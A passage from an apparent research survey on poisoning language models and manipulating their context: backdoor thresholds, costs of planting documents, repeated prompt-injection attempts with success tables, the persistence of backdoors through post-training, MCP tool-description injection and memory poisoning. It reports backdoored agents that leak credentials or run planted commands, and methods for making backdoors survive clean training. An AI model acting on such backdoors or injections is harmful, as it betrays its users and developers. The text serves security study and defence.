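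Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data, but the number was over ten times higher than in the experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo. The two experiments differ in model, task, settings and definition of success, and it isn't clear which difference matters most. *SilentCall* also found an upper limit. If poisoned examples outnumber clean ones, the model starts to misbehave without the trigger, so the backdoor is no longer hidden.

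The number of poisoned examples an attack needs seems to depend only weakly on the amount of clean data, but it can range from a few dozen to several hundred thousand depending on the behaviour, the trigger and the wording. The figure of 250 applies to making a base model write nonsense when a trigger appears.

### What the theory of poisoning predicts

A theory might be expected to say where the threshold lies for a given behaviour. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, do offer a scaling law, but for a different quantity. They ask how much worse a model gets at predicting ordinary clean text as the poisoned share of its training data grows. If ε is the poisoned share and Δ the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, their training runs fit

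Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training. The interesting part is the exponent a. If the loss that training minimises varies smoothly with the poisoned share, they prove that a should generally equal 2, so that a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers.

Their explanation is that rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information in the data. A learner that limits the influence of extreme examples keeps out some of the poison but loses some of that information, and the best compromise depends on the amount of poison. They worked this out exactly in a simplified model, where q describes how quickly extreme examples become rarer. When the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, a = q/(q+2). When data becomes abundant first, a = 2 − 2/q. If q is 3, a is 0.6 in the first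 case and about 1.33 in the second, so cutting the poison to a tenth would leave about 25% of the damage in the first case and 5% in the second.

The law does not predict how many documents a backdoor needs, and Halder and colleagues say they did not measure backdoor success. They also used larger poisoned shares than the backdoor experiments did. Their result is compatible with the 250-document finding, because a well-made backdoor barely affects the model's behavior on clean text and so would barely change Δ. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to consider the poisoned share of the training data, but the number of poisoned documents is a better guide for a backdoor that triggers one reaction to one rare string.

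### The cost of placing the documents

An attacker also has to get the documents into the corpus. By Graf and colleagues' rule, n poisoned documents take n/p attempts, where p is the chance that one attempt gets in. Here p is 0.13%, so 250 planted comments take the 190,000 attempts worked out earlier. This is an average, so an attacker who stops there has only about an even chance of reaching 250. If the comments survive independently of one another, about 213,000 attempts give a 95% chance.

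The larger problem is that this calculation combines two experiments that used texts of very different lengths. The planted comments were only about 50 tokens long, against 1,680 tokens for a document in the backdoor experiment. Souly and colleagues did not test poisoned documents that short. If the amount of text matters as well as the number of documents, matching their 420,000 tokens would take about 8,400 comments and 6.5 million attempts. For comments on randomly chosen pages, 190,000 attempts is therefore probably closer to a lower bound.

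By the same rule, the agent backdoor would take 1.9 million attempts for 2,500 documents and about 385 million for 500,000. Spam software can post a great deal, but a campaign of that size would be hard to hide from the companies that run comment systems.

### Altered demonstrations and planted passages

One injected text can change one answer, as the recruiter's message to "My Lord Arthur" showed. Manipulating the demonstrations in a prompt also takes very little text, though the main experiments on this are from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now old.

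Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, changed only the demonstrations in the prompt, not the user's input. They inserted, deleted or swapped letters or replaced a word, trying edits one after another and checking how the model's probabilities changed, while keeping each demonstration close to its original meaning. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. When LLaMA-7B sorted DBpedia texts by topic, the attack succeeded 59.39% of the time with one demonstration and 97.72% with eight. More demonstrations usually make a model more accurate, but they also give an attacker more text to edit.

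The attacker in that experiment had to search again for every input. Wang and colleagues also looked for a single set of altered demonstrations that would work on unseen inputs, and the best set reached 72.32% on DBpedia. A reusable set is closer to a real threat, since a developer writes a prompt once and uses it for every query.

Demonstrations can carry a backdoor as well. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, added a harmless sentence to some of the negative film reviews in a prompt and kept their labels correct. The model then tended to label any review containing that sentence as negative. Across three datasets, the attack succeeded 95.0% of the time on average against OPT, a family of open models from Meta. On film reviews, its success rate stayed above 90% once the attacker had altered more than four demonstrations.

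The attack's success depended heavily on where the trigger sentence appeared. With one OPT model, the attack succeeded 99.78% of the time when the trigger came at the end of each text, 36.19% when it came at the beginning and 19.80% when its position was random. In another version, Zhao and colleagues used the format of the prompt as the trigger, so the user's text did not need to contain anything unusual.

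Newer results show weaker effects. In the 2025 tests of swapped labels on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, described earlier, reversing the demonstrations made the model less accurate but never got it to adopt the reversed scheme. That attack contradicts the meanings the model has learned for "positive" and "negative", whereas a hidden trigger adds an association that doesn't conflict with anything it has learned. A few altered demonstrations can probably still do harm, but the rates above 90% were measured on models from 2022 and 2023.

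In a retrieval system, the number of passages an attacker must plant depends on how the search works. A chatbot with a document collection normally searches it and puts only the best-matching passages into the context. If it uses five, a single planted passage reaches the model if it ranks among them, and five could displace all the genuine ones. A bigger collection matters only because it may hold better matches that push the planted passage down the ranking. The attacker has to write text that fits each question, so corrupting the answers to a hundred unrelated questions could take a hundred passages or more. A backdoor in the weights doesn't require separate text for each question.

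### Attempts as a budget

A prompt injection that usually fails may still be worth repeating. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then k tries succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. The chance is about 10% for ten tries and 95% for 300. A developer who reports a 1% success rate has therefore said little about safety unless the number of tries is limited.

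Real tries are not independent, however. Some situations may be much more vulnerable than others, and repeating an attack where it cannot work gains nothing. For example, the agent backdoor with the rare-string trigger fired on 1.8% of single tries. If tries were independent, it would succeed at least once in 32 tries roughly 40% of the time, but Hu and colleagues measured 10.5%. On the other hand, an attacker who studies each failure can improve the next attempt.

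*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test of seven AI agents that read web pages, shows both effects. For each agent on each of 1,024 tasks, the attacker started with an existing injection and could revise it over up to 64 attempts. The original injections succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks. For four of the agents, the table compares the results after revision with what independent tries at the original rate would have produced.

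| Agent | First try | 64 independent tries (calculated) | Up to 64 revised tries (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |

On the first attempt, attacks succeeded about a quarter as often against GPT-5.5 as against Sonnet 5, but after 64 attempts they were about twice as likely to have succeeded against GPT-5.5. Ranking models by their single-attempt success rate can therefore put them in the wrong order.

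Success rates also depended on the attacker's goal. Against Sonnet 5, the revised attacks succeeded in 40.57% of cases when they only had to change the agent's answer, but in 7.90% when they had to make the agent change something in an application. Against GPT-5.5, the rates were 81.43% and 28.52%. An email sorter that only attaches a label is closer to the first case, and an agent that pays refunds is closer to the second.

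### Hundreds of tries against newer models

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues gave the attacker more tries and better tools in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a November 2026 report from Google DeepMind. Sixteen AI agents in eight teams searched for an injection that worked, shared notes, and could see one another's best attempts. Each agent could test 20 candidates, for up to 320 tries per scenario. In each of the 100 scenarios, the target model was using tools for a user's task, and the attacker could insert text into the result of the last tool call. The attack succeeded if the model then made a specific tool call unrelated to the task, with nearly every detail correct.

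The strongest attacker ran on Gemini 4 Argon, which was also one of the targets. The table shows the share of scenarios in which this attacker succeeded.

| Target model | Within 150 tries | Within 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
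| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

The developers of the last three models publish the weights. Against these models, 150 tries is more than an attacker needs. Gemini 4 Argon was much harder to attack, but the attacks on it did not become less effective with more tries. If every scenario were equally hard, its figures would imply a success chance of about 0.09% per try for the first 150 tries and 0.16% after that. The search for attacks seems to have improved faster than it used up the easy scenarios.

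An attempt's chance of success depends heavily on the attacker's model. When Kurakin and colleagues used the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, 150 attempts did not break Gemini 4 Argon in any of the 100 scenarios. The same number of attempts may therefore become more dangerous as attackers get better models, even if the target stays the same.

Developers report much lower figures. Kurakin and colleagues cite Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a test that reused injections people had written for a public competition. Less than 1% of them worked on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. This does not contradict the table, because nobody revised those injections to work against the new models.

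The table may overstate the danger to an ordinary user. Google switched off the defences that normally surround its models, and the requested action was harmless, so a model had no reason to refuse it. A real attacker also rarely gets to watch 320 attempts on the victim's exact task. However, they can practise on their own account with the same product, so that the attempts use the attacker's computing time and the victim sees only the final version.

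### What one unit of effort buys

An attacker who plants too few poisoned documents may achieve nothing, as 100 documents failed where 250 succeeded. With context manipulation, each attempt has its own chance of success. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success is about 40% after 50 attempts and 63% after 100. This favours context attackers with few resources, since they can stop at any time and keep whatever they have gained.

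A successful manipulation of the context usually changes one answer. If each malicious email has a 1% chance of working, a hundred emails produce one manipulated reply on average, whether they go to one person or a hundred. One edit to a web page can change more answers, because it reaches everyone whose assistant reads that page. An altered demonstration or system prompt reaches every user of one application.

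A successful poisoning of pretraining data reaches every user of the model, in every application built on it, and the attacker needs no more malicious text for a hundred million users than for a thousand. If the trigger is a rare string, though, the attacker still has to deliver it to each victim, which takes additional text per user. The file path that worked in 92.7% of prompts avoids this, since the victims supply it themselves.

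The numbers are much smaller for the company with the email sorter. If an injected email had a 2% chance of landing a complaint in the refund queue, a dishonest customer would need about 50 emails for each success. The temporary worker might need to mislabel 50 to 90 archived emails from the favoured sender if the task is as easy to learn as switching to German, and closer to 1,000 if it resembles a hidden tool call. Most customers haven't written that many emails, but a large business partner with a long correspondence could well have. If the poisoning worked, the sorter would treat all of that partner's later mail as refunds.

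## How long does poisoned training data keep its effect?

Suppose the temporary worker succeeds and the sorter now files one partner's complaints as refunds. The misfiling will not wear off with use, because the model's weights don't change while it answers. The misfiling ends only when somebody trains the model further or stops using it.

Persistence can be tested in three ways. The first is whether poisoned behaviour survives more training on clean data. The second, for poison that came in with the pretraining text, is whether it survives post-training. The third is whether it keeps working until the developer replaces the model. Researchers have run many experiments on further training and almost none on whether poison lasts until replacement.

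### More clean training

Once their Pythia model switched to German almost every time the trigger appeared, Souly and colleagues kept pretraining it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, repeating this for three mixtures of poisoned and clean data. The success rate fell slowly in all three cases, but not at the same pace. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so an early measurement would have ranked them wrongly.

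In a further run, the researchers inserted five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, at batch 142,000 of 143,000, and finished the schedule with clean text. The decline was roughly logarithmic. Each tenfold increase in clean training weakened the backdoor by about the same amount, so the curve was steep at first and then nearly flat. A little clean training also helped the attacker, because it soon stopped the model from switching language at strings that merely resembled the trigger, as it sometimes did straight after the poisoning.

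Backdoors from fine-tuning faded further. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first on all the poisoned examples and then on clean instruction data. After 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero, regardless of the number of poisoned examples.

A developer who adapts a downloaded model may have much less clean data than that. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave three coding models a backdoor and then trained them as such a developer might. When the agent read code containing a trigger comment, it was meant to run a command that sent a file of credentials to an outside server. The clean training began with 3,000 updates on successful coding sessions, followed by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well.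 The success rates below come from 100 prompts with one try each.

| Model size (weights) | After insertion | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning caused nearly all of the weakening of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning left what remained intact. When the researchers put the trigger at the earliest possible point in a session, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, and they could not establish why. The result for that model deserves some caution because the backdoored version solved 6.7% of a standard set of programming tasks, compared with 33.7% for the original. A developer who checked the download against its published scores would probably have rejected it.

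An attacker can also design a backdoor to last. For one small step of clean training, the effect on the backdoor is approximately

L(after) ≈ L(before) − η (g_b · g_c)

where L measures how poorly the model reproduces the planted behaviour, η is the size of the step, and g_b and g_c are the gradients for the backdoor and the clean task. A gradient describes how the weights would have to change to suit a given set of examples. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and clean training strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, clean training weakens it. Zhan and colleagues refined their backdoored models before release to make the planted behaviour stronger and bring its gradient closer to that of ordinary coding work. The success rate of the 7-billion-weight model after all the clean training rose from 20% to 76%, and that of the largest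 from 8% to 36%.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, used the same idea to choose the trigger. In their scenario, the user fine-tunes the model first on clean examples of the task the attacker targeted and then on unrelated tasks. Ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over these rounds, while the one with the chosen trigger kept more than 99%. Both methods require the attacker to train the model before the victim gets it, so they suit a dishonest supplier of weights much better than someone who posts comments for a crawler to find.

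### From base model to assistant

Pretraining poison has to get through a more demanding process, because post-training deliberately changes how the model behaves. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test this from start to finish. They pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and applied two kinds of clean post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers, and direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains it to favour the better of two answers. The team planted four behaviours in separate models:

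- Writing gibberish after a trigger. This survived almost perfectly, with gibberish in up to 100% of answers.
- Repeating the prompt after a trigger, which would let an attacker steal a hidden system prompt. Poisoned models with more than a billion weights leaked more of the prompt than clean models did under a hand-written extraction attack.
- Favouring one product over another, or asserting a false fact, with no trigger. The finished models still leaned towards the planted answer.
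- Complying with harmful requests after a trigger. The poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones, so this attack failed.

Three of the four attacks therefore persisted, although Zhang and colleagues used "persistent" for any measurable difference from a clean model, which is a weak standard. Even the failed attack had an effect, since the model often produced incoherent text when the trigger appeared. The researchers suspected that their models, trained on about 5% of the data in a full run, were too weak to learn anything so complicated. The gibberish attack was much more durable. It persisted when only 0.001% of the tokens, about a million, were poisoned, and it was about as strong at 0.01% as at 0.1%.

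The failure contradicted a well-known result from earlier the same year. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into Anthropic's Claude models and then gave the models safety training. One backdoor made the model insert security holes into code. According to the summary by Souly and colleagues, the backdoors survived the safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Zhan and colleagues add that the code backdoor stayed active under reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration the model inserted slightly more security holes afterwards, though the increase could have been noise.

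Zhang and colleagues fairly objected that Hubinger's team had inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, which an outside attacker could rarely do. *Sleeper Agents* is good evidence that safety training can fail to remove a firmly established backdoor, but it doesn't show whether text planted on the web can create one.

### A backdoor in a command-line agent

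The October 2026 experiments by Hu and colleagues come closest to combining the two halves, because they poisoned the pretraining text and produced an agent that could do real damage. In the main runs, every model was pretrained on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and the team trained each configuration three times. Clean post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on about 135,000 examples, half of them terminal tasks, plus some 15,000 safety examples. DPO on safety preferences came next, then reinforcement learning on command-line problems with checkable answers.

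Each prompt given to the finished agent contained one of the two triggers described earlier, either a file path with the name "anthropic" in it or a rare string pasted in beside an unrelated task. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 tries produced the malicious command, and the share of all tries that did.

| Trigger | Model size (weights) | At least one hit in 32 tries | Share of single tries |
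|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-try figure because a deployed agent reads the trigger many times, on many users' machines, and the attacker needs only one success. For a single user on a single occasion, the other column applies, and the attacker's chance is roughly one in two with the file path and about one in 55 with the rare string. About 7% of the file-path prompts never produced a hit, so some requests seem largely immune. The averages also combine very different runs. With the file path, the 1.7-billion-weight model's rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, depending on the random seed.

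Post-training made this backdoor stronger. Before it, the largest model produced the command on 30.2% of file-path prompts, with individual runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. After supervised fine-tuning the figure was 92.0%, and the later stages barely changed it (91.3% after DPO and 92.7% at the end). The researchers suggest that a base model cannot show what it has picked up because it has not yet learned the chat format used in the test prompts, and that fine-tuning teaches it this format. In the supplied coding models, by contrast, the backdoor already worked every time before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning could only weaken it.

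Models trained without poison never produced the command. Poisoned models never produced it on ordinary terminal tasks after post-training, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of tries on copies of the rare-string prompts with the trigger removed. After fine-tuning, the file-path backdoor worked about as well on paths that appeared in no poisoned document (92.0%) as on familiar paths (92.2%), so the model had learned a general pattern instead of memorizing specific paths.

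The figures in the table are for documents that stated the rule in prose. Documents that demonstrated it in a conversation reached only 3.2% with the file path and 0.0% with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a way of responding, which clean conversations in post-training can easily overwrite, while a stated rule teaches something more like a fact, which nothing in post-training contradicts. They did not test this explanation.

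With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, the largest model reached 1.4% on rare-string prompts, compared with 0% when the trigger was absent. The backdoor survived, but only barely, because the per-try rate was 0.07%, or about 22 hits in 32,000 tries, in a single training run.

### When post-training works against the backdoor

Some clean post-training appears to remove a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to plant a backdoor in four models of 1.7 to 8 billion weights. It made the models comply with harmful requests that contained a certain phrase. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) gave a success rate above 90%. Further training with either clean DPO or PPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a second model trained on people's preferences scores the answers, brought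 the success rate to nearly zero in every model.

Sanderson and colleagues argue that the backdoor was still in the model but inactive. Their evidence comes from poisoning the preference data as well. In a 1.7-billion-weight model, the attack succeeded 92.8% of the time with 1.5% of the DPO data poisoned alone, and every time with 0.5% of the fine-tuning data and 1% of the DPO data poisoned. With PPO, poisoning either stage alone had little effect, but poisoning both largely succeeded in the larger models.

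These results show that the effects of poison at two stages add up. They are weaker evidence that a backdoor lies dormant after clean training, because in those runs poisoned preference training replaced clean preference training. The team came closer to testing dormancy when it trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights using poisoned fine-tuning, then clean DPO, then PPO with poisoned preferences. The backdoor did not come back. A clean stage in between may therefore remove a backdoor more thoroughly than the word "deactivated" suggests.

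Souly and colleagues found that a small amount of targeted training can greatly weaken a backdoor. They took models with a language-switching backdoor and trained them to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 cut it to almost nothing in Pythia. A developer could do this deliberately only if they knew what the planted behaviour was.

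How long a backdoor lasts seems to depend a good deal on the behaviour it triggers. Hu, Zhang and Sanderson, each with colleagues, all used preference data from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF collection, which contains many examples of how to respond to harmful requests. Training on it left the command-running and gibberish backdoors intact, but backdoors for obeying harmful requests did not survive in either experiment that planted them. Zhang and colleagues' work gives the cleanest comparison, because the models, the amount of poison and the post-training were the same for every behaviour. Safety training repeatedly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so it counteracts planted compliance even when the trigger is absent, but it doesn't teach a model how to respond to a strange string or an unusual file path.

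### Why the studies disagree about model size

Hu and colleagues found that larger models retain the effects of poisoning more, and by the accounts above, so did Hubinger and colleagues. If this is true in general, the risk would grow with each generation of models. Graf and colleagues found that larger models retained less in the experiment that made models favour Citroën over Renault. At the highest dose, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the planted preference after fine-tuning on clean data, while the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15%. The dose also made little difference to what remained in the largest model, where 0.1% of poisoned tokens left a shift of 2.6 percentage points and a hundredth of that dose left 2.3.

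| Planted behaviour | Where the poison entered | Sizes (billion weights) | Effect of size after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a command at a file path | Pretraining | 0.6 to 4 | Larger models kept more |
| Repeating the prompt | Pretraining | 0.6 to 7 | Larger models leaked more |
| Writing gibberish | Pretraining | 0.6 to 7 | No clear pattern |
| Favouring one brand | Pretraining | 0.065 to 1.3 | Larger models kept less |
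| Leaking credentials | Supplied weights | 3 to 30 | No trend (7%, 20%, 8%) |
| Obeying harmful requests | Fine-tuning | 1.7 to 8 | Near zero at every size |

The amount of poison does not explain the conflict. Hu and colleagues trained all their main models on the same number of poisoned tokens, and the larger models kept more of the effect. Graf and colleagues trained each model on an amount of text proportional to its size, so at any given poisoning rate the largest model got twenty times as much poison as the smallest, but it still kept a smaller share of the effect.

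The variety of the poisoned text is a more likely explanation. Graf and colleagues built each poisoned corpus from 40 short question-and-answer texts, which must have recurred thousands of times at the higher doses. Hu and colleagues had a language model write documents across 10,000 topics and dozens of styles, from changelogs to forum answers. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but a larger model may memorize a few repeated passages without them affecting how it answers in a chat, while a rule that appears in thousands of different settings is harder to confine.

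Poison written as plain prose did not always last longer than poison written as labelled questions and answers. In the brand experiment, the unlabelled text kept the most effect in the smallest model but none in the largest, where the labelled text kept about 2 points. Both kinds of text acted out an exchange, whereas the successful documents about file paths stated a rule.

The tests also differ. Requiring only one hit in 32 tries is generous, because a backdoor that rarely fires can still count. The brand experiment used only 20 test questions for each pair of brands, so shifts of two or three points there are hard to distinguish from noise.

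Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great in commercial models, which are far larger than any they could train, but they say they lack the budget to confirm this. In their single runs with 50,000 documents, the middle-sized model was by far the most vulnerable, which gives some reason for doubt. The evidence so far supports no general rule about model size, so a forecast for a frontier model has to start from the specific behaviour and the method used to plant it.

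### Until somebody replaces the model

None of these experiments follows a poisoned model for as long as it is in use, so this part relies more on reasoning than on measurement. Graf and colleagues note that repairing a model poisoned during pretraining may require retraining it from scratch. This discards the backdoor along with the old weights, but it helps only if the new corpus excludes the poisoned documents. Web archives keep those documents. If the number of documents needed does not grow with model size, as the 250-document result suggests for simple behaviours, the same pages could poison a larger successor without further work by the attacker.

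Many new products are also not trained from scratch. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Composer 2, a coding model from the company Cursor, which began as the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and then went through more pretraining, a short round of fine-tuning and a lot of reinforcement learning. They cite it only to show how common the practice is. A customer who switches products may get another model descended from the same weights, and a backdoor in those weights would persist unless it faded during the later training.

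Some backdoors can stop working while the model is still in use. The one in the command-line agent makes the model fetch a script from a fixed address. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time to keep the attack current, but the backdoor fails if the address goes offline. A planted preference for a car brand doesn't depend on an outside address, so it keeps its effect as long as people ask the model about cars.

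For the company with the email sorter, how long the poison lasts depends on how the company refreshes the model. If it retrains a fresh copy of the original model every quarter but keeps the old labelled archive, each new sorter learns from the temporary worker's examples again. If it continues from last quarter's sorter and adds only new, correctly labelled emails, the effect should fade, perhaps slowly. The worst case is a company that saves labour by using the sorter's own decisions as the new labels. The poisoned sorter marks the partner's mail as refunds, and those decisions become the next quarter's training examples, so the effect persists long after the worker has left.

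## When does manipulated context outlast a single query?

A single injected email has no lasting effect on the sorter, unlike the temporary worker's mislabelled archive. Suppose a customer hides an instruction in a complaint, and build (a) of the sorter puts the email in the refund queue. The next email arrives in a new context and the weights have not changed, so the manipulation affects only that one answer.

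Manipulated context affects only a single query unless something carries the planted text, or the model's answer to it, into a later context. Many applications carry text over deliberately, because users want an assistant that follows a conversation and remembers their preferences. The effect then lasts as long as the carried-over text does, which can be a few minutes or many months.

### Text that the application reads again

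A chatbot rereads the whole conversation at every turn, so an instruction hidden in a pasted article can influence every later reply until the user starts a new conversation. The model's own manipulated replies also stay in the context, and later replies may follow their example. Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, describe how this could happen in a tool that rates how positive sentences are. The attacker plants demonstrations that give low scores to cheerful sentences about Fridays or sunny days, then submits a few sentences about chocolate on a Friday or a picnic in the sun. The tool may later give a low score to a sentence about chocolate at a picnic, even though it mentions neither Fridays nor sun. In their tests, altered demonstrations had more effect in a running conversation than on separate queries.

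A manipulated web page or shared document keeps affecting the assistants that read it until someone edits or removes it, or until search tools stop returning it. A passage planted in a company's document collection likewise affects answers to later queries, as long as it still ranks among the best matches.

A changed system prompt affects every user of the application until the developer corrects it. Guo and Cai define this attack formally. If sᵗ is the original system prompt, sᵖ the altered one and f(s, x) the model's answer to a user's message x, the attack succeeds when there is a non-empty set X of messages such that

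f(sᵖ, x) ≠ f(sᵗ, x) for every x in X.

One changed answer is enough to meet this definition, so the size of X matters in practice. In experiments on five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, adding an instruction, such as one to lower every score, worked on all the tasks. Altered demonstrations mostly affected messages that resembled them. Guo and Cai graded each attack only as highly, partly or not effective, so they give no success rates to compare with those of other attacks. They also assumed that the attacker had supplied the application or could already rewrite its system prompt, for example through a flaw in the application or a compromised software library. An attacker with that much access could often do more harm in other ways than by changing a prompt.

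Outsiders can more easily manipulate context across sessions through the descriptions of an agent's tools. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside services. The supplier's server sends the application a list of tools with their descriptions, which the application puts in the context. An instruction hidden in a description can therefore reach the model in every session until the user disconnects the tool.

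Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested seven applications that use MCP and found that five did not check descriptions for malicious content before passing them on. Users are also unlikely to notice malicious content. Claude Desktop and the coding tool Cline ask for approval before a tool runs, but users have to scroll sideways to read long values in full. Huang and colleagues also summarise MCPTox, an earlier benchmark that ran 1,312 malicious cases on 20 agents. The attacks succeeded up to 72.8% of the time, and every agent refused fewer than 3% of them, though the models in that test are now old.

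### How a memory gets poisoned

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, trace the poisoning of a long-term memory in an agent that looks after a user's email:

1. The agent reads text from outside, in this case an email claiming that a colleague has a new address.
2. The agent saves the claim in its memory. The user doesn't have to ask for this, because many such agents store something from every interaction.
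3. In a later session, the user asks the agent to write to the colleague. The application searches the memory and puts the false address in the context.
4. The agent sends the message to the attacker.

By then the original email is no longer in the context, and the attacker has done nothing since sending it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, write the process as two equations. When an assistant with memory M processes an input U, a writing step W may add notes to the memory:

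M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

When a later session brings a new input U′, a retrieval step R picks notes from the memory, and the model G produces its answer y with those notes in the context:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

The attacker controls only part of U, such as an attached document. The attack fails if W does not save the planted claim, R does not select it, or G does not use it.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways that manipulated context can enter an agent's memory. The agent may follow an instruction in a document to save something. It may also save a claim without being told to by the document, because its system prompt tells it to keep important facts. When a session gets too long, the agent may save a summary of it to memory, and an attacker can repeat a claim until it seems important enough to include. Some agents also turn a completed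 task into a reusable procedure, which can include a step that an attacker inserted. Each later run that finishes without an error then seems to confirm that the procedure is sound.

### How often a planted memory works

Pulipaka and colleagues limited the attacker to a single document, and the attacker could not see the memory or the later session. They paired ordinary documents, such as news articles and legal filings, with 700 false memories to plant. In one setup the model saved memories itself with a tool, as ChatGPT does, and in the other a separate program selected what to store from the conversation. The attacker had one attempt per document, but the researchers had first used a language model to refine the attack's general wording over many rounds.

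The table shows results for false memories meant to change an agent's actions, in tests where the model saved the memories itself. The last two columns are for later requests on a related topic.

| Model | Saved the planted memory | Memory retrieved later | Acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
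| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

The models differed most in how often they saved the planted memory. Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved it, but acted on it more often than not once it was there. Over the whole chain, the attack changed the agent's actions in 3.0% to 66.0% of related requests, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones. Part of the difference comes from the software around the model, since GPT-5.5 saved far fewer planted memories when the team ran it in setups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's.

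The team also tried 25 attacks on live assistants. In ChatGPT, 24 of them planted the memory, and 24 did so in Claude. The attacks had already worked in the laboratory, so the result shows that live products can be vulnerable but not how often a new attack would succeed.

Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two personal agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw saved the planted content in 34.25% of cases on average and HERMES in 66.67%. Once saved, the content influenced a later session 17.40% of the time in OpenClaw and 64.70% in HERMES. The overall success rate for both steps combined, averaged across the kinds of attack, was about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

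The agents' memory systems explain much of this gap. HERMES saves to memory more freely and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw looks in its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. For email, web pages and workplace chat, the researchers gave the agent the malicious text in a block labelled as untrusted data. A real agent would fetch the text itself, which could affect the results.

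Other benchmarks assume a memory that is easier to write to, and they report higher rates. Torres and colleagues tested five agent designs that record every interaction, so about 98% of planted emails entered memory, and about 60% later affected what the agent did. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases, and the planted memory produced the attacker's answer in 55% to 67% of them. Human reviewers had checked that the memory could store each case. Some cases came in through the user's own messages, which an outside attacker cannot normally write. Some of the paper's attacks also spread a false claim over several notes, which mislead the model only when it reads them together.

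### How long a planted memory keeps working

Those tests each look at a single later task or session, so they can't show how quickly the effect fades. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed agents through 155 task sequences of up to 60 sessions. Each session started with a fresh context, and only the memory carried over. The attacker's text appeared once, in the result of one tool call, usually in the first session. They tested five memory systems, which store such things as linked notes, extracted facts or graphs of relations, and mainly used the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

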